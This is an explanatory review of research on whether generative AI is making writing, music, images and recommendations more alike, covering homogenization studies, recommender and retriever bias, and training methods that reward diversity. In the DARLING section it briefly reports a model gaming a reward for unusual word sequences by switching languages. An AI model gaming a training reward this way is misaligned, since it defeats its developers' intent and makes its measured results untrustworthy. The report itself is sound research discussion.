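*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, tracks three kinds of writing from January 2018 onward: 318,490 stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, 379,583 articles from the American local news site Patch, and the abstracts of 80,238 computer science papers. For each month, it measures how much the texts differed in complexity, using a score that combines four measures of vocabulary with one of sentence structure.

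After ChatGPT's release, texts became more alike in complexity in all three collections. Abstracts had been converging since 2018, but the pace then nearly tripled. Stories had shown no clear trend and then converged gradually. Local news had been growing slightly more varied until it suddenly became more uniform at the end of 2022.

The researchers also tested whether the share of texts a detector flagged as AI-written helped predict how varied writing would be some months later. It did for abstracts and stories, but not for news. They suggest that editorial standards may have protected news from AI, although they chose Patch partly because it regulates its writers less than larger outlets do. Editorial standards also wouldn't explain why news had the only sudden drop. Few local reporters could have adopted ChatGPT within weeks, so a change in who wrote for Patch could explain the drop at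 least as well as AI use could.

Several of the vocabulary measures, including the ratio of distinct words to all words, also depend on text length. If stories became more similar in length, their complexity scores would probably become more similar too, even if nobody's style had changed.

In a separate test, the researchers had three models rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with neutral instructions such as "rephrase". They report that this reduced the variance in complexity by 21–50%, which is the study's best-known figure. Their results table also includes smaller reductions, and one combination of model and instruction increased the variance among abstracts by 23%.

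The 21–50% figure applies when a model rewrites every text. It doesn't measure how much writing has changed since 2022, because only some people have used AI in that time. Suppose the complexity scores of human texts have a variance of 1, and AI rewriting reduces this to 0.7 but raises the average score by one point. If a random fifth of writers use AI, the variance across all texts rises to 1.10, because AI-assisted texts now differ from the rest. It falls to 0.7 only when everyone uses AI. Average scores did rise in all three collections, so partial adoption could have made writing either more or less varied.

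AI rewriting also weakened clues about the author. Computer models trained to predict writers' traits were about six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten texts, and their predictions of age group were barely better than chance. They more often classified the writers of these texts as older, male and politically liberal. But the models were trained only on the original texts, so some of the drop in accuracy may be because they had no examples of AI's style. Training them on rewritten texts would show how many clues had disappeared.

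### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Academic writing was already converging before researchers had chatbots. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. From 2009 to 2020, between 0.37% and 0.41% of the four-word phrases in each year's papers appeared in more than one paper. The share was above that range in every year from 2021 to 2025, peaking at 0.45%.

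The timing of this rise doesn't fit AI's influence. The rise began three conferences before the first one whose authors could have used these tools, and the share fell back to 0.39% in 2026, when AI use was probably most widespread. Standard text can also distort such counts. The phrases that papers from 2020 shared most came from a permission notice, which appeared in only 6% of the papers from 2019.

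*More of the same?* (2026) finds a longer-lasting increase. In eight searches of CORE, a large collection of research papers, more papers closely resembled other work in 2025 than on average in 2015–2020. The researchers compared each paper with a sample of fixed size, which matters because a paper is more likely to have a near-twin in a larger sample. They think language models have plausibly sped up a convergence that was already under way, but they didn't separate AI's effect from the older trend.

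A 2026 retraction shows how easily such a study can go wrong. In August, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. In November, Liu redid the analysis on all 6,056,593 comments and withdrew the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

The original similarity measure rose and fell with the length of the comments. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022, which made them look increasingly varied. Their length then levelled off, which looked like a break in the trend. When Liu compared only comments of similar length, the effect disappeared. Liu also tried more than two thousand other dates in place of ChatGPT's release date, and about 40% of them produced a larger difference between the two camps.

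One change remained after the correction. Comments from the left and the right became more similar between 2019 and 2022, but this convergence ended before ChatGPT was released.

### Shared words

The clearest trace of AI in published writing is in the vocabulary. Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked 12 words associated with language models in six scholarly databases and found that use of "delve" rose about 1,500% between 2022 and 2024. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues identified 454 words that were unusually common in research abstracts in 2024, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Most were stylistic verbs and adjectives, such as "unparalleled", that had little to do with the research.

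*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) looked for the same effect in news. Juzek gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences in each language, all from before ChatGPT, and compared its endings with the journalists' own. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the words the model favoured most in 24 of the 34 languages.

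Juzek then checked how often the 20 words that the model overused most in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, an average increase of 15.1%. Use of a comparison set of words, which the model and journalists used about equally, fell by 4.5%. The results ranged from an 89% rise in Romanian to a 33% fall in Persian. Swings that large suggest that the mix of news sites in the collection also changed, which Juzek acknowledges he couldn't control for.

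Even where AI caused the rise, very little AI-written text may be enough to produce it. If the model wrote one sentence ending in every thousand, the use of "emphasize" would increase by about a third. In English news, the combined use of the 20 words rose by 25.5%. When Juzek used the 50 most overused words in each language instead of 20, the average rise fell to 9.9%.

A popular new word doesn't necessarily make writing more uniform, either. If every journalist used to write "stress" and half of them switch to "emphasize", their vocabulary becomes more varied. It becomes uniform again only if the other half follow. Juzek says his results don't imply that languages are already becoming more similar overall.

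People also seem to be picking up the words in speech. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development went through 740,249 hours of content and found that words ChatGPT favours were becoming more common in conversation. But some of the speakers may have been reading from scripts.

### Shared ideas

Most of this research concerns style. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) criticizes studies of scientific writing for focusing on generic words and calls for the same analysis of words that express a paper's ideas.

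*Creative link between words and ideas* compares personal statements written before and after ChatGPT's release by 372,793 applicants to four US universities. After the release, the essays' vocabulary became more varied, but their content became more alike. Someone who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that AI had made the essays more diverse.

A court ruling may also have contributed to the trend among these applicants. In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions but allowed universities to consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives, which gave many people a reason to write about similar subjects. The researchers also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. These results make AI a plausible cause of at least part of the trend, but they don't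 show how large a part.

In science, the evidence on ideas is mixed. *Study says AI narrows research focus* (Zou, 2026) reports on a study of 41.3 million papers, which found that research using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. But the papers span nearly 50 years, so most of the AI can't have been chatbots. Scientists who use AI to analyse data will favour questions with plenty of data, which could narrow research even if each paper had an original style.

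*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that researchers who adopted language models drew on more diverse earlier work. This finding is compatible with convergence in research topics, because scientists can read more widely while working on a narrower set of problems.

### Who publishes, and who used AI

The same researchers found that scientists submit many more manuscripts after they adopt language models. This increase alone can change the average paper. If one scientist in five uses AI and writes 50% more papers than before, AI users' share of all papers rises from 20% to 27%. A style common among them therefore spreads even if nobody else changes how they write.

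Convergence can also come from writers who were at a disadvantage. *Bridging Language Barriers* (2025) covers more than a million research abstracts and finds that native and non-native English speakers have become more alike in how varied their vocabulary is. Many non-native authors would welcome this, since reviewers may now be less likely to mark them down for their English. The researchers inferred who was a native speaker from the origins of authors' names, which must have misclassified many people, such as someone named Singh who grew up in Birmingham.

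*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that AI-assisted papers from other countries moved towards the style of American papers after ChatGPT's release. The shift was small, but there was no such trend before the release, which makes an older cause less likely.

Researchers rarely know which papers used AI, so that study identified them partly by telltale keywords. This can exaggerate convergence, because papers selected for sharing certain words will tend to look alike. Sourati and colleagues face a related problem because their detector flags highly predictable text, and their complexity score partly measures how unpredictable the wording is. They argue that the problem is limited because they track the spread of complexity and not its level, but a general shift towards conventional prose could still affect both.

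Liang and colleagues (2025) used changes in word frequencies to estimate AI use across whole fields without labelling individual papers. They estimated that up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers contained AI-modified text. Their method is useful for comparing fields, but it can't show whether the papers that used AI are the ones that became more alike.

### When some countries got AI first

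The best evidence that AI has made published writing more alike comes from the petition website Change.org. In 2023, it introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada had the tool from 2 October, but Australians got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses this delay as a natural experiment, in which circumstances create groups much like those in a planned experiment.

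The researchers compared the change in petitions from the first three countries with the change in Australia's over the same period. Any worldwide trend, including the use of ChatGPT outside the site, should have affected all four countries similarly. They also needed to know only who had access to the tool, not who had used AI.

Access raised the average cosine similarity between petitions by 0.056, from a baseline of 0.240. Once again, different people's texts became more alike even though individual texts used a slightly more varied vocabulary than before. Titles used fewer plain verbs such as "stop" and "let", and more verbs such as "implement" and "establish".

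The tool seems to have written more than half of the petitions posted by people with access to it, so its effect on those petitions was probably larger than the average effect. If exactly half came from the tool, a quarter of all pairs would consist of two AI-written petitions. If those pairs accounted for the whole increase, their similarity would have risen from 0.24 to about 0.46.

Part of the increase may come from length, as in Liu's retracted study, because access to the tool also made the median petition 49% longer. Corpus and colleagues used a different embedding model, which may be less sensitive to length, but comparing petitions of similar length would settle the question. They also added the similarity analysis after registering their plans for the rest of the study. Even so, an increase that appears in three countries when they get the tool is much harder to attribute to other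 causes than a trend that starts around the time of ChatGPT's release.

Change.org may be an extreme case. Everyone there used the same model with the same hidden instructions, and most writers probably wanted a competent petition more than an original one. Independent raters found petitions from after the tool's launch better written and more persuasive, but access to the tool did not increase comments or signatures.

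National bans are less useful as tests than they look because they are easy to evade. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) finds that programmers' output in Italy fell noticeably but briefly, as people found ways around the block. More Italians began using Tor, a network that hides where a user is. A month would also be too short to detect a change in novels or albums, which take much longer to make. Outages have the same problems, and people can now switch to another chatbot.

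De Rooij and Biskjaer's review included other real-world comparisons, of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Dolan reports that the review found a small but statistically significant fall in the diversity of ideas. Few studies contributed to that estimate, so it could easily change.

### Pictures

The best-known study of published images, by Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee in 2024, dates from the early days of image generators. It covered more than four million artworks from over 50,000 users of an online art platform. Artists who adopted AI posted more work, and viewers were more likely to mark it as a favourite. But their work became less novel on average, in both subject matter and appearance.

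The most original subjects became more novel over time, even as the average declined. Adopters therefore reached some new ideas but also produced a great deal of familiar work. This may be worthwhile if people mainly remember the best pictures, but it is worse for anyone who has to search through the rest. The gain applied only to subject matter, since the most visually novel pictures became less visually novel.

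The artists in the study chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have wanted to post more pictures anyway. Image generators have also improved a lot since the study. Newer research, such as Hintze and colleagues' experiments with loops of pictures and captions, has mostly tested the models themselves, so we have little evidence on whether the pictures people publish in 2026 are more alike.

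### Half the uploads, little of the listening

AI has changed the supply of music faster than that of any other art. When Deezer began counting in January 2025, fully AI-generated tracks made up about 10% of daily uploads, according to The Next Web (2026). By April 2026 the share was 44%. It peaked in June at more than half, or about 90,000 tracks a day, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

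AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If the 85% still applied in mid-2026, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

Fraud explains much of the growth in generated songs uploaded to streaming services. Most services pay musicians from a shared pool, in proportion to their share of plays. A fraudster can upload thousands of generated songs and have bots spread plays across them, which attracts less attention than millions of plays of a single song. These uploaders don't need an audience, so the number of tracks they produce is a poor measure of what people want to hear.

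A larger supply changes listening only if people play the new songs. If a service has a million songs with equal numbers of plays, and someone uploads another million that nobody plays, the catalogue doubles but the effective number of songs people hear is still one million. AI music could still affect variety indirectly, because if fake plays take money from musicians with small audiences, some of them may stop recording. Deezer says it prevents this loss of income by excluding fraudulent streams from its payments.

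AI tracks get a low share of streams partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations. On a service that recommended them, people might play many more. When Deezer first noticed AI songs, its researchers wondered whether they had found a new niche genre or a change in young people's taste. Manuel Moussallam of Deezer told Michigan Public (2025) that neither had happened so far and that much of the music was essentially spam.

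Deezer also has a commercial interest in these figures. It licenses its AI detector to other companies, which are more likely to buy it if they think they face a large volume of AI music. It also presents itself as the service that protects listeners and artists from AI music. The figures may well be accurate, but they come from a single company's catalogue and detector.

The same interest affects a survey Ipsos ran for Deezer among 9,000 people in eight countries. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of music streamers believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer contrasts this with its own data on more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026. Nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track.

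Many listeners probably have AI songs in their playlists without knowing it, but the two figures describe different people. Deezer advertises its labels for AI music, so its new subscribers may include many who had already noticed such songs and disliked them. A proper comparison would ask people what they think is in their playlists and then check those playlists.

Having at least one AI track is also a very low threshold. If one song in every thousand were AI-generated, a random library of 850 songs would contain at least one about 57% of the time. Its owner could still listen almost entirely to human music, and might never have played the AI song again after saving it. To show that listening had changed, Deezer would have to report what share of these people's plays went to AI tracks.

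## What happens when AI ranks and recommends creative work

Language models now also influence which works reach an audience. Someone can ask a chatbot to recommend a novel, describe a mood and get a playlist, or read an AI-written search answer that draws on only a few web pages. A publisher can have a model read manuscripts before an editor does. Barrie, Bail and colleagues (2026) write in *Polarization by Default* that companies increasingly use these models to curate and rank what people create.

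### What people play and what people write about

An ordinary music recommender learns from what people play, so it can't detect that a listener wants music for a night drive or predict who will like a song that nobody has played.

A language model learns mainly from text. In the simplest recommender design, software puts the user's request and history into a prompt, the model writes a list of titles, and the software looks them up in the catalogue (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel, *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, 2024). In another design, the model sums up the user's taste in a paragraph, and the software finds songs whose written descriptions have embeddings similar to the paragraph's.

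An ordinary recommender has the most data on music that people often play, while a language model has the most on music that people often write about. A record with forty listeners and one enthusiastic review could therefore do better with a language model, and a band that plays at every wedding in Oran but that nobody writes about could do worse.

Listeners can ask a language model for exactly what they want, including something obscure, but a vague request gets them the model's default suggestions. Contributors to Salon (2025) asked ChatGPT 100 times for a Baskin-Robbins ice cream flavour, posing as a different customer each time, and it suggested one of the two most popular flavours 96 times.

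### Fewer hits, but poorer guesses

Lichtenberg and colleagues compared both kinds of recommender on the same five samples of 1,000 users from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Each system suggested ten films per user. To measure popularity bias, the researchers averaged the logarithm of each suggested film's number of ratings, then subtracted the same average for the films the user had watched. The table converts this difference into a ratio, where 1 means the suggested films were as popular as those the user had watched.

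| Recommender | Popularity compared with the user's own films | Lists with at least one film the user had really watched (held back for the test) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from similar users | 1.9 times | 41% |
| Ordinary, from similar films | 2.6 times | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 times | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 times | 8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.5 times | 5% |

The language models mostly favoured hits less than the ordinary recommenders did. But they were much worse at predicting what people watched, partly because they were given only one person's history, while the ordinary recommenders had everyone's ratings. Avoiding hits is also easy if accuracy doesn't matter, since random suggestions were far less popular than the films people had watched.

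This measure also can't show whether a system makes people more alike. A system that suggested the same ten moderately popular films to everyone could have an average popularity bias of zero.

These models are now old, and later evidence is less favourable. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, by Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), cites findings that language models' recommendations tend to be less diverse than those of ordinary recommenders. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compares how often less popular items appear among models' right and wrong predictions, and concludes that popularity bias persists. That comparison mainly tests whether models are worse at predicting interest in less popular items. Such a weakness could narrow what people see, but it isn't the same as recommending hits too often.

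### Whose music counts

In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral, a French model, for the "Top 100" singers, bands, composers and other musicians. Americans dominated the lists, and musicians from Asia and Africa hardly appeared. The language of the prompt made little difference. Spanish prompts slightly increased the share of musicians from Spain and South America, but Chinese prompts did not clearly favour musicians from China.

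The models also rated each country's music for qualities such as creativity and complexity. Western countries again did best, although India scored higher for tradition. Kruspe suggests that the training text may describe music from places like India as folklore rather than as pop or classical music.

These lists have no baseline from an ordinary recommender or a group of people. A "Top 100" request is also a request for famous names, and an American magazine might well print a similar list. The results show the models' defaults, but a listener who mentions loving Ethiopian jazz might get quite different recommendations.

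Sguerra and colleagues studied something closer to personal recommendation. They had three models describe the musical taste of 64 Deezer employees, basing each description on 15 songs the person had played. The employees then rated how well each description fitted them, without knowing that some described other people.

People with narrow taste found their descriptions more accurate than people with broad taste did. Descriptions got higher ratings when more of the songs were American and lower ratings when more of them were rap. The result for rap held after the researchers adjusted for people's age and taste. One participant who usually played a lot of reggae complained that the descriptions never mentioned it. A recommender that relied on such a description would have no basis for suggesting reggae.

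However, the descriptions people liked best led to only slightly better recommendations, so a poor description may not do much harm. The genre results are also uncertain because the study had only 64 participants, all from one company.

### Agents that choose for people

Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School has warned that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences" (CBS News, *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, June 2026). *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), the research behind her warning, tests what happens when an AI agent makes choices on someone's behalf.

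In one study, GPT-4o made choices on behalf of 1,000 American Facebook users, repeatedly picking between two pages that the user already followed. A generic agent was given no information about the user. A personalised agent was given the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their posts. Compared with random choices from the same pairs, the generic agent's choices were more popular by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalised agent's by 0.08. Their choices also covered a narrower range of topics, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.31 for the personalised agent.

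But this study can't show that agents choose more narrowly than people do, because it compares agents with a coin toss. Anyone who likes some kinds of page more than others would probably choose a narrower range than a coin toss would produce.

The other study compared agents with people directly. Each of 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. GPT-5 mini then chose the same number for each person, either with no information about them or with a summary of their ChatGPT history. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from people's own, in standard deviations.

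| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for less popular items | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of categories | +0.29 | −0.02 (no clear difference) |
| Variety measured with embeddings | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent chose items that were much more popular than the ones people chose, but each of its lists was slightly more varied. Because it had no information about individual users, it probably gave different people much the same list. If so, each person would see more variety while different people's lists became more alike, as happened with Ana and Ben.

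The personalised agent chose less popular items than people did, and its lists were narrower on only one of the two measures. This is fairly weak support for Matz's warning. Columbia Business School says in its summary of the research that both kinds of agent steered people towards popular options, but that was true only in the Facebook study.

A follow-up test gives the warning more support. When the researchers gave agents a person's actual choices of films, books or podcasts instead of the ChatGPT summary, the agents' choices were more popular and less varied. The same happened when agents chose one item at a time instead of a whole list. Streaming services have this kind of history and often have to choose the next song, so their agents could narrow people's choices more than the main result suggests.

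People with unusual or varied taste were also generally no more likely than others to get unusual or varied lists. Agents that had seen a person's earlier choices were better at matching the list to that person's taste in these ways, especially when they chose the whole list at once.

People's own choices hardly changed when ChatGPT ordered the items on the screen. Letting an agent choose may therefore matter much more than letting it rank. But participants could browse all 150 items, whereas nobody can browse millions of songs, so ranking probably has more influence on a real service.

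### Whether search favours AI-written text

Search engines, and chatbots that look things up, often use a retriever, a program that ranks passages by how closely their embeddings match a query. Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that retrievers tend to rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this "source bias". Researchers test for it by having a language model rewrite human passages, mixing the two versions, and checking which the retriever ranks higher.

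Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result but found that it depends on training. In a test with scientific claims, the retriever Contriever ranked a relevant human passage first for 27.7% of queries and a relevant AI passage first for 22.7%. After further training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people have marked as relevant, Contriever ranked human passages first for 24.0% of queries and AI passages first for 31.0%. Other retrievers without this training favoured human text on one dataset and AI text on another.

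Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every dataset, although some of the differences could be due to chance. On average, AI passages took about 55% of the top five places, with higher places given more weight. Results for the other eight retrievers were mixed, and some clearly favoured human text.

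AI passages were often shorter, but the five retrievers still favoured them when the researchers made them longer. Huang and colleagues think retrievers learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance, because the passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and predictable than the rest. AI text also tends to be more fluent and predictable, so these retrievers would favour it too.

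Fluency can't be the whole explanation, though. In their own data, a passage's predictability explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in its score. Xion and Nejdl also measured predictability with the retrievers themselves and found that it matched relevance little better than chance.

Most of this evidence comes from factual passages, not stories or songs. Xion and Nejdl cite findings of a similar preference for AI-generated images and videos, which makes it more plausible that the problem extends to creative work.

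### Models as judges

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by AI. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing which descriptions were by AI. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the AI description.

| | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: models |
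|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models' preference for AI text was strongest for products. For films, it was 12 percentage points stronger than people's when GPT-4 wrote the summary, but no stronger when GPT-3.5 did. Some models also tended to choose whichever description came first. GPT-4 did so for 73% of film pairs, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

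The films all predated 2013, so the study tested for a preference for AI-written summaries, not for AI-made films. A director who made a film without AI could still benefit from having a chatbot write the summary.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the models may be rewarding a polished style, or that the AI descriptions may be better. The human comparison partly answers the second point, because people should have preferred better descriptions too. But only six people judged each type of item, so a larger group could easily change the gap, especially for films. Yu presents no new data, so the letter is not a failed replication.

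A model might favour AI's style when the author isn't identified, but mark the same text down if it is labelled as AI-written. Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities (2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and several language models judged which of two texts better captured a particular style. The researchers sometimes swapped the labels identifying each text as human- or AI-written. Both groups favoured texts labelled as human-written, and the models' bias was 2.5 times as strong as people's. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* also found that models answering questions from several sources can favour those labelled as human-written.

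### When models rank the work of similar models

Suppose AI writes half the stories on a website, and the site's ranker gives them 55% of readers' attention, as in Huang and colleagues' average result. If AI's share of each new round of stories matches its share of attention in the previous round, and the ranker keeps favoring AI stories by the same ratio, AI's share of stories grows to 73% after five rounds and 88% after ten. If attention doesn't affect what people write or publish, AI's share stays at 50%.

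None of the studies above measured this loop on a live platform. Huang and colleagues warn that the loop could amplify AI text, but they tested only the ranking. It is still an inference that writers would change their work to suit a ranker, and that readers would follow its choices closely enough to make this worthwhile.

When Xion and Nejdl trained retrievers on AI-written passages, the retrievers developed a strong preference for AI text. A search company could therefore unintentionally strengthen its ranker's bias by training it on an increasingly AI-written web.

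Hiring is a close parallel because applicants use language models to improve their résumés and employers use language models to screen applicants. Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tested whether models favour their own work. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports a self-preference bias of 68% to 88% across major models, even with content quality held equal. Models favoured their own résumés over those written by other models and by people. If AI first readers in publishing behaved the same way, writers would have a reason to use the publisher's model. But the researchers simulated the hiring process, and a résumé has much less room for originality than a novel.

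A larger share of AI work also wouldn't necessarily reduce variety. The loop would make stories more alike only if AI stories were more alike than the human ones they replaced, or if the ranker chose the most typical stories. Tests of models' outputs make the first condition plausible for text. A ranker that chose typical stories would hurt unusual AI writing more than conventional AI writing, and could also favour people who write predictably.

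Music generators and recommenders could each push regional styles aside. *Bias beyond Borders* found that five of six regional genres from the generator Mureka were pulled towards pop and rock. Suno's opera and ghazals, a South Asian form of sung poetry, were also closer to pop. If a chatbot with the defaults Kruspe found also recommended the music, listeners might rarely come across ghazals, and those they heard might sound like pop. Human-made ghazals could still reach listeners through a recommender that learned from what South Asian listeners play.

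## Trials of ways to keep output and listening varied

Jiang and colleagues concluded in *Artificial Hivemind* that developers would have to train AI models differently to make their answers less alike, which would leave writers and publishers with little to do but wait. Their evidence was that answers stayed much alike under min-p, a way of choosing a model's next word that is supposed to add variety. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one method's failure is no evidence about the others. They also point out that when min-p's inventors had people rate its output, the raters did not find it more varied.

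### Rewarding variety during training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. If answers with river metaphors score slightly higher than the rest, the model can learn to use river metaphors in almost every answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed what the score rewards. In their method, DARLING, the model writes eight answers, and a classifier trained on human judgements decides which of them mean the same thing. The reward for answer i, out of n answers, is

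rewardᵢ = qualityᵢ × (number of other answers with a different meaning) / (n − 1)

Suppose a model writes four metaphors for time. Three compare it to a river and have a quality of 0.9, and one compares it to a sandwich and has a quality of 0.6. Each metaphor's reward is its quality multiplied by the fraction of the other three that it differs from. Each river metaphor differs from only one, so its reward is 0.3. The sandwich metaphor differs from all three, so its reward is 0.6, and training makes it more likely even though it is weaker. If its quality were only 0.2, its reward would be lower than that of the river metaphors. Multiplying by quality keeps the reward for nonsense low, even when it differs from every other answer.

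The researchers compared DARLING against training on quality alone and against DivPO, the method from *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025). DivPO trains a model to prefer the most unusual answer among those that pass a quality threshold. The table shows results for a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Further training | Answers GPT-4o preferred to a reference model's | Distinct answers per request |
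|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the variety. DARLING avoided that loss and improved quality more, perhaps because the model explored more kinds of answers during training. DARLING barely increased this model's variety, but it raised a larger model's number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26.

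These counts may overstate DARLING's effect on variety. The classifier used in training and the one that counted distinct answers were trained on the same human judgements, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that such a classifier counts as different. Other AI models judged the quality of the answers.

One of the paper's own examples also suggests a drawback. A user asks for the name of one shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the reasoning. Before DARLING, the larger model answered "Amazon" all four times. Afterwards its answers were more varied (Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again), but it justified each one at length, despite being told the reasoning wasn't needed.

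The choice of reward matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual sequences of words instead of different meanings, a model training on mathematics earned the reward by switching languages and commenting on how hard the problem was.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen variety that a model already produces occasionally. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) therefore widen the model's range first. They train a base model on novels and stories, then add back 60% of the difference between the original base model and its assistant version. Adding back more makes the model follow instructions better but also brings back the assistant version's habits.

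In the second stage of the DivLM method, the model writes ten stories for each prompt. It earns a reward for spreading them evenly over genres, styles and tones, and for giving the characters different names. A story counts towards the reward only if it passes at least two of three basic checks: it fits the prompt, is complete, and contains no commentary about itself.

DivLM raised the average embedding distance between Llama's stories for the same prompt from 0.125 to 0.226. Stories people wrote for the same prompts had a distance of 0.297, so DivLM closed more than half of the gap. Few studies of remedies include a human baseline like this.

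Three people rated sets of five stories from DivLM and from two other training methods, DDPO and DQO, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Embedding distance | Diversity, rated by people | Quality, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivLM | 0.226 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| DDPO | 0.236 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| DQO | 0.135 | 2.82 | 4.01 |

DDPO's stories had the highest embedding distance, but people found them much less varied than DivLM's. Fewer than 2% of DDPO's stories were complete, and broken stories can easily be far apart in embedding space. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos think poor quality may also have lowered the diversity ratings. Even so, a developer who looked only at embedding distance would have chosen DDPO, the method readers liked least.

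The researchers also tried using embedding distance itself as the reward. The distance rose to 0.230, but the mix of narrative styles became less even than before any training.

The raters didn't see stories from the original model, so we don't know how much more varied they would have found DivLM's. Both test models were also small, with at most nine billion parameters. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) tested a related approach on models with up to 32 billion parameters. It teaches a model when to write like its base version and when to follow instructions like an assistant. People rated its output more creative than the ordinary assistant's in 70.3% of comparisons, but more creative answers don't necessarily differ more from one another.

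Retraining helps even people who never think to ask for variety, because strangers who type the same request would get different answers more often. But if every developer rewarded an even spread over the same nine genres, each model's output could become more varied while the models stayed as similar to one another as before. Neither DARLING's test nor DivLM's compared different models trained in the same way.

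### Asking for variety

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]" on 15 models and 12 topics. The first added the word "creative". The others told the model to avoid clichés, to borrow from an unexpected domain, to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most language models would write and then do something else.

All five raised embedding-based diversity on most comparisons. The poet did best, raising the pooled effective rank from 43.7 to 120.2, but the number of distinct ideas that a language model could identify did not clearly rise. Telling the model to avoid what other models would write didn't clearly raise that number either.

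There is some sign that the ideas themselves became more varied. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and some of those may have expressed the same common idea in fancier language. A company that used effective rank as its target could improve its score by adding one sentence to its chatbot's hidden instructions, while its users kept getting much the same few ideas.

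*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a different sort of request. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The idea comes from a theory about the people who rate answers during post-training. Among 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, they tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. If several answers are equally good, training on such ratings changes their probabilities to

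p_new ∝ p_base^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how firmly training holds the model to its base version. If the base model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a sandwich in 10%, a γ of 2 changes these shares to 78%, 20% and 2%. A γ of 4 raises the river's share to 94%.

A model trained this way returns the most typical joke when someone asks for one, but the most typical response to a request for five is a list of different jokes. In tests on creative writing, verbalized sampling made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

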